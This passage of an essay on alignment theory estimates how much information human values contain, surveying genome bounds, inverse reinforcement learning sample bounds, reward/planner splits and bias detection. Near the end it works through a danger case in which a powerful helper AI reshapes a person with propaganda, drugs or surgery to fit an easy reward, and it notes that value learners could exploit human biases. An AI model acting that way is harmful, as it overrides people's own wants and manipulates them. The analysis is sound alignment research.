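The genome limits how many specific parts can be inborn. For example, malnourished people burn less energy to keep warm, which requires a connection between two particular groups of neurons. A commenter under *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* points out that nothing in chemistry favors that connection over countless useless ones, so specifying it must take up some of the information in about 25,000 genes. But this response is a bodily reflex, not a value. A count of inborn parts includes reflexes, drives and sources of bias, so someone still has to sort them.

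Listeners raised two related problems with Wentworth's proposal. One observed that people in the Stone Age had different values from people today, so genes alone leave much of what we care about undetermined. Wentworth replied that data from the relevant culture would supply the rest. Another asked whether the genes for cognition amount to a simulated human, and if so, how anyone would extract a good enough subset of that human's values. More data about the culture doesn't answer the second question, because a faithful reconstruction of a person would include their biases as well as their values.

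The reward function R of a split is different from the brain's inborn training signal, which neuroscientists also call a reward. A footnote in *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites the researcher Steven Byrnes for the idea that the brainstem's "steering system" would take thousands of lines of pseudocode. Assuming 5,000 lines of 40 characters each, that is about 200 kilobytes. A commenter on the post objected that the length of such a signal does not limit the length of the values a brain learns from it, because the brain's experience also shapes them. For example, a signal that rewards sugar could leave one adult wanting dessert and another wanting to be rid of the craving.

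### Estimates from textbooks

After the genome bound, Dearnaley asks the more practical question of how much developers would have to tell a mildly superhuman system about people before they could trust it to cure cancer, for example, without doing something terrible. He answers with several comparisons.

- Parenting: a handful of good books, about 10 megabytes with some illustrations, can make a noticeable difference to how well people raise children. Dearnaley puts everything parents have learned on the subject at about 100 megabytes.
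- Zookeeping: ten 1,000-page volumes on keeping animals and ten on veterinary medicine should be enough for one species. That is also about 100 megabytes, or a gigabyte with many illustrations.
- A library on human welfare: a hundred large volumes on each of a hundred subjects, such as medicine, ergonomics and sociology, would take about 100 gigabytes, or a terabyte with illustrations.

This gives Dearnaley's range of 10^8 to 10^12 bytes. He means it to be enough for a system that keeps learning and corrects itself when people complain, not the size of a complete account of human values, which he suspects would be vast in any usable format.

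Dearnaley measures the size of a care manual. Much of such a manual concerns neither wants nor errors. A safe dose of a drug, for instance, is a fact about the body that matters to somebody who already wants the patient to live. Where a manual does cover wants, its writers have usually separated them from errors before anyone counts the bytes. Dearnaley imagines a child complaining that it is unfair to have to go to bed by ten. The author of a parenting book wouldn't take that complaint as settling what is good for the child. The book's advice depends on the author's judgment about which of a child's demands to satisfy, and another author might judge differently in a book of the same length.

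The zookeeping comparison avoids the question of how to separate wants from mistakes. Zookeepers mainly try to keep their animals alive, breeding and free of obvious distress, and they can do this without an account of what a panda wants or when it is mistaken. Dearnaley grants that life in a zoo isn't great and argues only that such treatment would be much better than extinction. 100 megabytes may be a reasonable estimate of how much a system must know to keep people alive, but we can infer little from it about the length of the intended reward function.

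### Counting features instead of bits

In *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, Zarncke suggests that evolution squeezed human motivation through a small number of channels, and calculates how many demonstrations a learner would need if values had 10 features or 1,000. The formula comes from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), a paper on programs that learn a task by watching somebody do it.

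In their setting, k known features describe each state s, and each feature is a number between 0 and 1. For driving, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another, and a second whether it is in the middle lane. The reward is a weighted sum of the features,

R(s) = w · φ(s),

where φ(s) is the list of features and w is a list of weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The learner knows the features but not the weights. A policy's expected reward then depends only on μ(π), the discounted total it accumulates of each feature, because its value is w · μ(π). A learner who matches the demonstrator's totals will earn nearly the same reward, whatever the weights are.

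The totals have to come from a limited number of demonstrations, which introduces errors. Abbeel and Ng prove that it suffices to observe m demonstrations, with

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

Here ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward, δ is the acceptable probability of failure, and γ is the discount factor, so that 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. Zarncke takes ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The formula then gives the following numbers of demonstrations:

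| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, about 10 steps | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| γ = 0.99, about 100 steps | 120 million | 21 billion |

Zarncke's warning that we are doomed if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples comes from the bottom right figure. Going from 1,000 features to 10 reduces the number of samples required by a factor of 177, which the post rounds to 200.

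But the theorem gives a number of demonstrations that is enough, and fewer might do. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, prove a bound that removes the factor k in front of the logarithm:

m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ),

where ε′ is at most a third of ε. The improvement is possible because the weights add up to at most 1, so the error in the reward can never exceed the largest error in any single feature total. Abbeel and Ng's proof controls the combined error over all the features, which is a stricter requirement. With γ = 0.99 and no other sources of error, the new formula gives 108 million demonstrations for 10 features and 191 million for 1,000. A hundred times as many features now requires less than twice as many demonstrations. Syed and Schapire believe, citing a personal communication from Abbeel, that this part of their analysis applies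 to one of the original algorithms too. So the calculation gives little support to the idea that high-dimensional values are hopeless to learn.

It also does not measure how much information is needed to learn values. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the true reward function, and their guarantee holds even if it doesn't. Matching the totals works equally well whether the true weights are w or −w. The guarantee is about copying the expert, and Syed and Schapire point out the drawback that the learner will perform about as badly as the expert when the expert performs badly.

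A learner can match the chocolate buyer perfectly, as the theorem promises, and still never get what the buyer wants. Suppose three features record whether the offer is £1, £2 or £3. If the wheel stops at each number half the time, the buyer offers £1 half the time and £3 the other half. A learner with the same feature totals also offers £1 and £3 equally often. If the buyer wants to pay £2 and nothing else, both always score zero.

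Using the formula to count the samples needed to learn values assumes that matching the demonstrator is good enough, which is easy to miss when the demonstrator is called an expert. Abbeel and Ng allow that the expert may try to maximize reward and fail. Even so, one version of their algorithm repeatedly searches for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, and so treats the expert's regular habits as signs of what the expert wants. Someone has to choose this split before the count begins. Syed and Schapire's learner can outperform the expert, but only because they assume they know whether more of each feature is better or worse. This assumption rules out the negated reward function, and someone has to supply that information about values before the first demonstration.

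### A dimension is not a bit

Even with the right split, the number of features is not enough to calculate a description length. At 16 bits each, 1,000 weights take 16,000 bits, or two kilobytes, but that is the length of the reward function only for someone who already has programs that compute all 1,000 features. A weight for "has just hit another car" takes 16 bits, while a program that recognizes collisions in camera images may take millions of bits.

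One commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cited language models as evidence that values are low-dimensional. Training a model to write insecure code can also make it give bad medical advice and praise Hitler, and researchers have found that one or a few directions in the model's internal activity often control this change. Another commenter replied that such a direction shows how the model rates things on a scale of goodness it has already learned, and does not describe goodness itself. The model probably has only one or a few directions for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number.

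The first commenter accepted this and proposed a different measure. The model's knowledge of goodness must be somewhere in its weights, and some of these models have only 8 billion weights. At one byte per weight, a decent approximation of goodness fits into 8 gigabytes, along with everything else the model knows. The commenter wanted to know what fraction of the weights encodes goodness, since that would give its real encoding length.

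This upper bound is sound if the model's approximation is good enough for the purpose at hand, but it is very loose because the same weights also store grammar, geography and much else. It applies to goodness as the model learned it from text, which contains people's judgments about mistakes as well as the mistakes themselves. A model trained on that text can learn that anchoring is a bias and also pick up biases that hardly any of the writers noticed. The mix of training text and the later training both influenced this split between values and mistakes, though nobody chose it explicitly.

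### Counts that take a trained model as given

Someone who already has the 8 gigabytes may need very little more. A full description of the reward function can use the model as its first part:

K(R) ≤ K(M) + K(R | M) + O(1),

where M is the trained model. A small value of K(R | M) doesn't make the reward function simple, because the description may rely on information that the model already contains.

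*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures conditional lengths of this kind for ordinary tasks. The hypothesis is roughly that a language model acquires nearly all its abilities in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, and that later training mainly makes them accessible. The paper defines *task complexity* as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target performance on a task. It estimates this length for mathematical reasoning, machine translation and instruction following, taking each of three models as given.

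Programs as short as a few kilobytes were enough to adapt pretrained models to these tasks. The experimenters also compared versions of models from different stages of training. Models with only pretraining could perform strongly, but this often took a program of megabytes to gigabytes, while less than a kilobyte was enough after later training. These figures are upper bounds. The drop also shows how much the count depends on which model is taken as given, because starting from the later model leaves out the bits that the later training put into it.

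None of the three tasks is to state what people want, though instruction following comes closest. To run the same experiment on values, someone would have to write a test and decide which answers score well. An answer key that gives full marks for "the buyer wants to pay £2" already contains the intended split, at least for that question. The length of the shortest program that passes the test would then measure how many bits it takes to get those answers out of the model. A test based on a different split could give a similar number.

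A model that predicts people perfectly could predict both what the chocolate buyer will offer and what he would call a mistake, but someone would still have to choose which prediction to use. "What would he offer for the bar?" and "What is the bar worth to him?" are each about 30 characters, or 240 bits. The first question is about his behavior, including the effect of anchoring, while the second leaves room to correct for that effect.

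Dearnaley's proposal has the same feature. It also takes a language model as given and counts only the prompts and other material specific to alignment. His sample prompts ask how happy or unhappy a person would be under certain conditions, what they would complain about most, and how strongly they would complain. A child with an early bedtime may complain bitterly and be happier the next day, so a system that tries to minimize complaints would treat the child differently from one that tries to maximize happiness. The happiness and complaint prompts are both short, and their lengths give no reason to prefer one.

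In a discussion under *The big picture of alignment talk part 1*, Wentworth said that getting enough bits is less difficult than getting bits that are actually about human values. For example, if the right prompt for a trained model is 240 bits long, there are up to 2^240 others of the same length, and the model's success at predicting behavior does not identify the right one.

The table sets out what each estimate measures and assumes.

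| Estimate | Object measured | Treatment of biases | Taken as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 gigabytes, from genomes (*Kolomogorov complexity of human values*) | What it takes to simulate people | Included with wants; simulated research must separate them | Physics, unlimited computing, a way to recognize values |
| 25 megabytes, from a failed derivation (*Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*) | Meaningful human DNA | Inborn sources of bias included | Cell machinery, everything learned after birth |
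| 83 megabytes, converted from constrained bases (Ponting) | DNA that selection has preserved | Inborn sources of bias included | Cell machinery, everything learned after birth |
| Tens or hundreds of simple parts (*The big picture of alignment talk part 1*) | Inborn generators of values | Not separated from wants | Data like the data people grow up with |
| 10^8 to 10^12 bytes, from textbooks (*Kolomogorov complexity of human values*) | Instructions for looking after people | Sorted by the books' authors, or ignored | A language model, the internet |
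| 1.2 million to 21 billion demonstrations (*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*) | Data needed to match a demonstrator | Copied from the demonstrator | The features, the environment, an expert |
| At most 8 gigabytes, from model size (comment on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*) | A whole language model | As learned from text and later training | Software to run the model |
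| Under a kilobyte to a few kilobytes (*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*) | A program that gets a model to perform a task | Depends on who sets the target | The trained model, the target |

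## Fixing the split with assumptions or further evidence, and the price of each

To count the bits in what the chocolate buyer wants, we first have to decide whether he wants to pay £2. Armstrong and Mindermann call a belief that settles such questions a *normative assumption*. It makes some reward functions more likely than others, or it defines what counts as roughly rational behavior. Nobody can learn it from observation alone. Since people often agree about one another's mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions.

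Assumptions take bits to state, and there is a limit on how cheap they can be. Suppose a program takes in a person's complete policy π, together with some further evidence E, and returns the intended split. Then

K(p, R | π) ≤ K(program) + K(E | π) + O(1).

By the definition of conditional description length, any information in the intended split that is not in the policy must come from the program, which contains the assumptions, or from further evidence that is not already in the policy. The total amount of information needed is large whatever the method if Conjecture 9 is true, but a short assumption could be enough if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true.

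Further experiments on behavior add no information once the complete policy is known, but they can help a real observer, who has seen only a small part of it.

### Trusting what people say they regret

Armstrong considers someone who has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and who then says whether they are happy with the gift. They say they are happy when they get the sword and unhappy when they get the iPhone. They may want the sword, or they may want the iPhone and like saying the opposite of what they feel. If we assume that expressions of regret reflect what people want, only reward functions that favor the sword remain.

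It is still possible, though strange, that the person wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and fails at lying. Suppose we now let them influence which gift they get, and they try for the sword. To keep that reading, we need a planner that succeeds at getting gifts but fails at lying about them. Such a planner takes more bits to describe than one that is simply competent, so a preference for simplicity finally helps.

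For one gift, the assumption supplies one bit, whether the person wanted the sword or the iPhone. The same rule supplies a bit for every other gift from what the person says, so a program of a few hundred bits could settle thousands of questions. But Armstrong himself called the regret assumption "kinda" correct, and people also thank a formal relative for a present they dislike. To get their wants right, the rule needs a description of when people are sincere. If that description has 1,000 exceptions of 100 bits each, the total rises to about 100,000 bits.

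### Rules about planners

A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, so that their mistakes are random. It takes only a few hundred bits to write down, but it makes a recurring error look like a preference. The chocolate buyer offers £1 every time he sees a low number, so the assumption implies that he wants to pay £1 after seeing one. *Supervised Reward Inference* also cites a 2023 proof that, when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small inaccuracy in the assumed planner can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

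Another idea is to forbid the degenerate splits. In the exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong remarked that two bits of information would exclude all three. But other splits that are almost as degenerate still satisfy the new rule. Excluding those takes more information, and whoever keeps adding exclusions ends up more or less writing out the intended split by hand.

If the intended split is 1,000 bits longer than the policy, then pairing the indifferent planner p_π with reward functions that store arbitrary bits gives about 2^1,000 compatible rival splits no longer than the intended one, ignoring small overheads. Identifying the intended split among that many takes about 1,000 bits. A single rule can exclude a great many rivals at once, but close variants of them often satisfy the rule, as happens when the rule requires planners to respond to their reward functions.

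A commenter under Armstrong's *Reward learning summary* proposed a prior that favors competent planners. A planner gets higher prior probability the more reward it would earn, on average, from a randomly chosen reward function, with simple functions more likely to be chosen. The commenter called this an evolutionary prior, reasoning that planners that do well with whatever goal they have are more likely to exist, and thought it would remove the problem.

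We can test this on the shopper with 112 choices. Suppose the banner affects 14 of her 28 pairs. Suppose also that a planner's score is the percentage of the time it picks the better good for a random reward function, and that each extra percentage point doubles the planner's prior probability.

| Reading | Planner's score | Bits gained or lost relative to the display effect as an error |
|---|---|---|
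| Everything wanted | 100% | +12.5 |
| Display effect as an error | 87.5% | 0 |
| Nothing wanted | 50% | −37.5 |
| Ranking reversed | 12.5% | −75 |

The prior separates the intended split from its negation by 75 bits, which simplicity cannot do. But it also makes the reading in which she wants everything she does nearly 6,000 times as probable as the intended one. Longer tasks with delayed consequences do not change this, because a perfectly rational planner gets the highest possible score and still reproduces any policy when combined with R_π.

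A program for the proposal might take only a thousand bits, though no computer could compute the exact average over all reward functions. To make the program favor the right reading, someone would have to specify how incompetent people are and in which situations. That addition could be nearly as long as the list of errors it was supposed to help find.

In another discussion, someone suggested to Armstrong that we assume human values are simple and people are quite good at achieving them. They granted that the inferred values would be wrong and that a system pursuing them might keep drugged brains in vats, but thought this would still be closer to what people want than a universe full of paperclips. Armstrong disagreed, because a preference for simple values favors the conclusion that people have none. He wrote that an accurate account of how people fall short of their values would fix this,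 but that producing the account is the hard part.

### Learning how people err when their goal is known

Experimenters can measure how much the number shifts the chocolate buyer's offers if they know what he is trying to offer. For example, they could run a game in which he wins a prize for offering £2. If he offers £1 after a low number and £3 after a high one, the number shifts his offers down or up by £1. If they assume that it has the same effect when he spends his own money, they can infer from his real offers that he wants to pay £2.

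In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated people in small grid worlds. They supplied the true reward functions for a set of training tasks, unlike in their experiment where the learned rewards were close to arbitrary. A neural network learned to act as the planner by producing the behavior that matched each known reward function. Given new behavior, the program then searched for the reward function that would make the trained planner produce it. They applied the method only to worlds small enough to write out as a table.

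*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) leaves out the planner and trains a network to predict rewards directly from behavior. One part of the network compresses several recordings of behavior into a short summary of the task. Another part takes that summary and a state of the world, and predicts that state's reward. Each training task comes with some recorded behavior and a sample of states labeled with their known rewards.

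The main tests used a simulated robot arm that either reaches for a target or picks up an object and places it somewhere. The demonstrations were deliberately bad. In some, the arm moved at random much of the time. In others, it reached for a point displaced from the goal, and in the hardest, it circled a wrong position. There were also gestures, in which the arm pointed toward where the object should go without picking anything up. A new program then learned the task using only the inferred rewards. It was scored by how much of the initial distance to the goal it closed, as a fraction.

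From gestures alone, it scored 0.82 on picking and placing, compared with 0.90 for a program trained on the true rewards. Programs that imitated the gestures scored zero or less. From the circling demonstrations, it scored 0.93 on reaching and 0.78 on picking and placing when trained on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labeled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labeled states each, those scores fell to 0.50 and 0.02. On the grid worlds from 2019, a version trained on 5,000 pairs of policies and reward functions matched or beat the older method for every kind of simulated error.

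The method copes well with a strange error if the error still reveals the goal. An arm that always reaches for the mirror image of the target is very informative once the network has seen labeled examples. The labels settle the sign, which simplicity leaves open. Random noise is harder because it destroys information. Most failures came from gaps in the labels. When the new program explored states that nobody had labeled, the inferred rewards could be wrong, and the program sometimes got stuck collecting rewards that did not exist.

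The full data set for reaching contains 12.8 million reward labels, but the experimenters had to know far less than that suggests, because a simulator computed every label from the position of the target. Storing 1,280 target positions at 16 bits for each of three coordinates takes about 61,000 bits, or just under eight kilobytes, plus the program that turns a position into a reward.

*Supervised Reward Inference* proves that, with unlimited data, the inferred reward approaches the best possible average over the reward functions that could have produced the behavior. The proof assumes a flexible enough network, perfect training, and new behavior from the same source as the training examples. The average depends on how common each reward function was in training. If nobody in the training set ever wants to please the experimenter, the network will never infer that anyone does.

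With real people, the same-source condition becomes a normative assumption: subjects adopt the goal the experimenter assigns, and they make the same errors when they pursue their own goals. Behavior cannot confirm this, because by Theorem 1 a planner can handle assigned goals in one way and everything else in any way at all. For example, a student who picks the first answer on a quiz may be careless, but the same student may take the first seat on a bus because they don't mind where they sit.

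Still, this is one of the better candidates for a short program that infers wants from behavior. The program would only have to find the situations in the complete policy that come with an assigned goal, work out the errors made in them, and assume the same errors elsewhere. That might take thousands of bits, plus a way of recognizing which instruction assigns which goal. It would take more if the errors depend on the stakes or on whose money it is, since the program would then have to encode that dependence.

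Labels can also come from people who judge someone else's behavior. Armstrong's example is a company that wants to remove clickbait, which he roughly defines as content people are likely to click on but would not really want to see. Programmers choose the first examples, label the doubtful cases and decide when the filter works well enough. Each yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit, and the programmers choose the label based on their own view of what users want.

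Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a system that learns people's values will inevitably learn about their irrationalities too, and can then exploit them. For example, a shop that knows that seeing a high number raises a buyer's offer by £1 can correct for the effect, but it can also exploit it by putting a high number above the shelf.

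### Separating wants from mistaken beliefs

Many errors come from false beliefs. Someone who never goes to the gym may dislike exercise, or may wrongly believe that the gym is always full. Rawat and Rust explain that economists who try to infer preferences and beliefs together have more unknowns than data. In the gym example, with two states and two actions, the policy contains only two independent numbers, but there are nine unknowns: the discount factor, four rewards and four beliefs about where the actions lead.

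The usual fix is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Researchers can then estimate the beliefs from data on what actually happens. The assumption takes very few bits to state, perhaps a hundred, but it rules out every mistaken belief. If the gym is really half empty, researchers must conclude that a person who stays at home dislikes exercise, even if she stays there because she wrongly thinks the gym is crowded.

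Sometimes the reward is obvious and researchers can infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players choosing where to serve. The researchers assumed that a player gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and they restricted the form that beliefs could take. They could then identify players' beliefs about how serve direction affects their chance of winning. Few parts of life have such an agreed score, so in most of them, researchers who fix the reward in advance are assuming the values that they are supposed to measure.

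*From Observation to Intervention*, a paper from October 2026, analyzes people who misperceive the results of their choices. Its simulated user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with an unknown probability μ of success. The user starts with beliefs about these probabilities and updates those beliefs after every result. For each choice, the user draws one plausible success rate per option from the current beliefs and picks the option with the highest drawn rate.

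A user with a fixed perceptual bias sees a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. From this user's point of view, an option succeeds with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

Suppose someone chooses between two restaurants whose meals are good 80 percent and 30 percent of the time. They recognize every good meal but also remember half of the bad ones as good, so u = 1 and v = 0.5. The restaurants then seem good 90 percent and 65 percent of the time. By the theorem, this person's choices have exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased diner with the same initial beliefs whose restaurants really are good 90 percent and 65 percent of the time. Someone who saw every good meal as bad and every bad one as good would choose like an unbiased diner whose restaurants were good 20 percent and 70 percent of the time.

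In simulations, programs given up to 800 of a user's choices classified the user as biased or unbiased with an accuracy of 0.500, the same as tossing a coin. An observer who also saw the results of those choices could tell whether the user was biased. So the missing evidence is about the world, and someone who knows how good the restaurants are doesn't face this particular problem.

Confirmation bias works differently because it depends on what the user already believes. In the paper's model, the user notices every success, but the more they expect an option to succeed, the less likely they are to notice when it fails. This user can get stuck on a worse option forever. After 1,000 rounds in one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones.

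An observer can expose this bias by making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user learns from the failures and leaves, while a biased user misses most of them and stays. If the user was confident enough in the option at the start, then after enough forced failures the observer can identify the type of user from a single further choice, with as small a chance of error as the observer likes. For one set of simulated users, 90 percent separation was theoretically guaranteed after 260 forced failures, but 16 were enough in practice. A gentler version, in which the observer never dictates a choice and only makes options fail when the user picks them, took 27 rounds. It reduced the average number of failures for an unbiased user from 16.1 to 9.6.

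The test can fail to detect a fixed bias. If v = 0, the user overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success. A forced failure then looks like a failure to both the biased user and the unbiased user in the other environment, so both react the same way. Nobody yet knows which interventions would expose a fixed bias with v above zero, or whether passive observation could be enough to detect confirmation bias.

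All these results come from simulated users. The paper points out that 16 failures in a row would drive most real users away, that experimenters should never fabricate outcomes, and that detecting a bias doesn't make anyone better off.

The test answers a yes-or-no question, so it gives at most one bit. To get it, the observer must assume that the user wants successes and chooses according to the model, which might take a few thousand bits to write down. Without that assumption, the observer can't rule out that someone who sticks with a failing option is just fond of it, as football fans are of a losing team. An observer with the complete policy could predict how the fan reacts to 16 defeats, but would still have to decide whether to call that reaction loyalty or confirmation bias.

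### Looking inside the person

Theorem 1 concerns an observer who knows a person's full policy but nothing about the process that produces it. Brain activity provides evidence that isn't in the policy, so it could supply bits that observing more behavior cannot.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are the seven of hearts, the tens of clubs and spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. She has a full house, which Bob can beat only with the two remaining tens. That is one of the 990 pairs he could have, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and sends the money to the winner. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may be attracted to Bob, expect to lose, and hope that a big win will put him in a good mood. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

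Suppose we could read the algorithm in her head. One algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates the chance from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Both lead to the same action here, but someone who reads the code can see whether she wants money or Bob.

*Figuring out what Alice wants* acknowledges the objection that the uncertainty would not persist in practice, because we could watch Alice play other hands, including some where she knows what Bob is holding. If she then folded whenever she would win, we would conclude that she wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that interpreting another human being this way already requires a huge number of normative assumptions. Under the negated split, an Alice who always folds winning hands wants the money but is consistently terrible at getting it.

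To read the algorithm, we have to know what its variables mean. The code for the Alice who is after Bob compares a number called P_win with one half. If that number stored her chance of losing, the same code would call when she was likely to win, and we would conclude that she wants money. We can learn which it is from the programmer's label if the label is accurate, but nothing in a brain is labeled.

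Someone made this point to Armstrong with a chess computer. One program gives good positions high scores and picks the highest, while another gives them low scores and picks the lowest. If the second program runs on a machine that stores positive and negative numbers the opposite way round, the same wires carry the same signals in both machines, so we cannot tell from the hardware which program is trying to win. Armstrong agreed that we would have to work out what the symbols in a human brain refer to, which philosophers call the symbol grounding problem.

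Experiments can do part of this. If we gave Alice better cards and some quantity in her brain rose each time, that quantity would probably track her chance of winning, not of losing. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that brain scans such as fMRI can help a little, because they partly show how a brain handles particular concepts and images.

But even with a perfectly labeled brain, an observer would have to decide which states to count as wants. A good enough scan of a smoker who is trying to quit might find both a craving and a resolution to quit. Pointing to one of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a brain takes about 37 bits, and saying whether more of its activity is good or bad takes one more. A want surely involves many neurons, and no list of them would carry over to the next person, so a useful assumption would have to describe the kind of state that counts as a want.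 This description could be fairly short if brains contain a distinct system for wants. Otherwise, it has to choose case by case between craving and resolution, habit and affection, and so on.

### Acting without choosing a split

Perhaps nobody needs to find the right reward function in order to act well. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep every reward function that fits the evidence and choose whatever does best under the worst of them. If F is the set of reward functions that fit, and L(R, x) is the loss from choosing x when R is true, they choose the x that minimizes

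max over R in F of L(R, x).

The smallest value of this maximum also measures how uninformative the evidence is for the task at hand.

Their example is a simulated person who travels along a three-lane road and values the objects on it, a ball at 0.7, a triangle at 0.2 and a square at 0.1. Without knowing these values, the learner has to estimate how much better the person would find always steering right than always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The reward functions that fit the learner's evidence, one demonstration and five comparisons, give answers anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The learner therefore reports the midpoint, 0.2, which cannot be wrong by more than 0.82. If it picked an arbitrary reward function from the set instead, it could be wrong by 1.64.

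The guarantee halves the worst possible error, but the range still includes negative numbers, so the evidence does not even show that the person prefers steering right. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that some problems have no robust solution because even the best choice loses too much in the worst case. Researchers must then collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

How well this works depends on the assumptions that produced the set of candidate reward functions. If the planner is known and only reward shaping remains, every candidate gives the same difference in value between two policies, so the comparison has no error. If the planner is unknown, every reward function fits the behavior, and so does its negation, which makes the range of differences symmetric around zero. The robust answer to "how much better is steering right?" is then zero, whatever the person has done.

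Suppose a helper is buying chocolate on someone's behalf and can offer £1, £2 or £3. Exactly one of these offers is right, and nothing rules any of them out. The most robust policy is to pick one at random, which is wrong two times out of three. The helper would do the same without ever having met that person. Identifying the right offer takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. Those bits would remove the error, but they have to come from an assumption about the person.

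The alternative is to give each reward function a probability and do what is best on average. This requires a prior, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe a danger in leaving some probability on bad reward functions. A helper with enough power could use propaganda, drugs or brain surgery to make the person pursue some easy goal perfectly. The resulting behavior would fit a reward function under which the person wanted the easy goal all along, on the condition that someone changed them first, even though most people would say that the helper had overridden what the person wants.

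Suppose a task lasts ten steps and the most that can be earned on any reward function is 10. Left alone, the person earns 4. If the helper changes them, they earn 10 under the odd reward function and 3.9 under the ordinary one. Even if the odd one has a probability of only 2 percent, changing them is worth 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 3.9 = 4.022 on average, slightly more than leaving them alone. An assumption that lowered the probability below 1.6 percent would prevent this, and that takes only about six bits, starting from even odds. But the helper also chooses the easy goal. If it finds one that lowers the person's reward under the ordinary function only from 4 to 3.99, the probability has to be below 0.17 percent.

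## Whether the choice of split is arbitrary, and which arguments it affects

If different splits give different counts, the number of bits in human values might seem to be whatever the person counting would like it to be. That conclusion runs together three claims:

1. Behavior does not determine the split.
2. Nothing determines the split.
3. Any split is as good as any other.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved only the first claim. The second doesn't follow from it, because something other than behavior might determine a split, such as the workings of the person's brain, the judgments of other people, or the meaning of the word "want". The third doesn't follow from the second either. Nothing about the Earth makes one flat map the correct one, but a Mercator map, on which Greenland looks about as big as Africa, is a bad choice for comparing areas. Similarly, a split can be bad for its purpose,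 as the reversed ranking is for a friend who shops on someone's behalf.

### A stance that people share

Armstrong accepts something close to the second claim and rejects the third. In the exchange with Kokotajlo, he described splitting someone into a planner and a reward function as a version of the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for interpreting a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett takes this stance to predict what people will do, while Armstrong takes it to satisfy their preferences. Armstrong thinks the split is not a natural fact about the world.

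Someone who has seen the shopper choose in 40 of her 112 situations can use a ranking to predict many of her other choices, but can't predict any of them from a bare list of what she took. So as long as the data are incomplete, some splits are better for prediction than others. But the reversed ranking predicts her choices just as well as the ordinary one.

Armstrong argued that the choice is not arbitrary because people share normative assumptions and so take much the same stance toward one another. He added that the split is simple only for someone who already has a human theory of mind, the capacity to attribute thoughts and wants to others. If T stands for that capacity, K(p, R | π, T) may be small even though K(p, R | π) is large. Because people can't switch off T, they tend to leave it out when they estimate the size of the intended split by introspection.

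Shared assumptions can still be wrong, and they don't settle every case, since people also disagree about one another's mistakes. We can also ask people what they think of their own changing preferences. In *Do I contradict myself?*, a short essay on inconsistency, the writer's favorite movie depends on the writer's mood. The writer would like more control over these moods, and perhaps to be rid of the worst ones, but would not want to lose mood changes altogether. An observer who saw only the movie choices might call them inconsistent, but the writer would disagree. The essay also suggests that so many experiments on inconsistency use money because hardly anyone defends valuing a pound differently from one moment to the next.

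### The split as a fact about the brain

A realist about the split thinks it is a fact about how the brain produces behavior. In an account of why alignment is hard, the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor assumes that the brain can be modeled well as containing one or more approximate maximizers of expected utility, parts that choose actions by estimating how well each one serves some goal. She grants that the assumption is problematic in some ways and expects psychology and neuroscience to fill in the details. If it is true, the reward function is whatever those parts maximize, and identifying it is a matter of discovery rather than choice.

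Taylor uses avoiding pain as her example of a human value. She prefers it to boredom, a common example that seems to her a high-level reaction serving other values. She prefers it partly because of pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but do not mind it. This suggests that a want can disappear while perception and planning remain, as we would expect if the brain handled wants separately.

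She also expects values to be redundant, like the contents of a trained neural network, so losing a part need not ruin the whole. This is one reason she doubts that a nearly complete specification of values would be nearly worthless. If she is right, an AI system would need fewer bits than an exact description of values contains.

Taylor also argues, without relying on neuroscience, that if people do not really have values, then they do not really value alignment, and there is nothing to align an AI system to. Anyone who argues about alignment therefore has to assume that human values exist in some sense. This is a good reply to the third claim but a weak one to Armstrong, who agrees that people have values and disputes only whether facts about the world determine them without further assumptions.

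Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, takes a position in between. Economists have two accounts of why young people start smoking. In one, the smoker carries out a stable long-term plan and makes no mistake. In the other, cues such as the sight of a cigarette temporarily weaken the smoker's concern for the long run. Both accounts can predict the same uptake of smoking, the same response to an expected price rise and the same stated wish to quit. They differ in what should happen in the brain. The activity of dopamine neurons resembles a prediction error,

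δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

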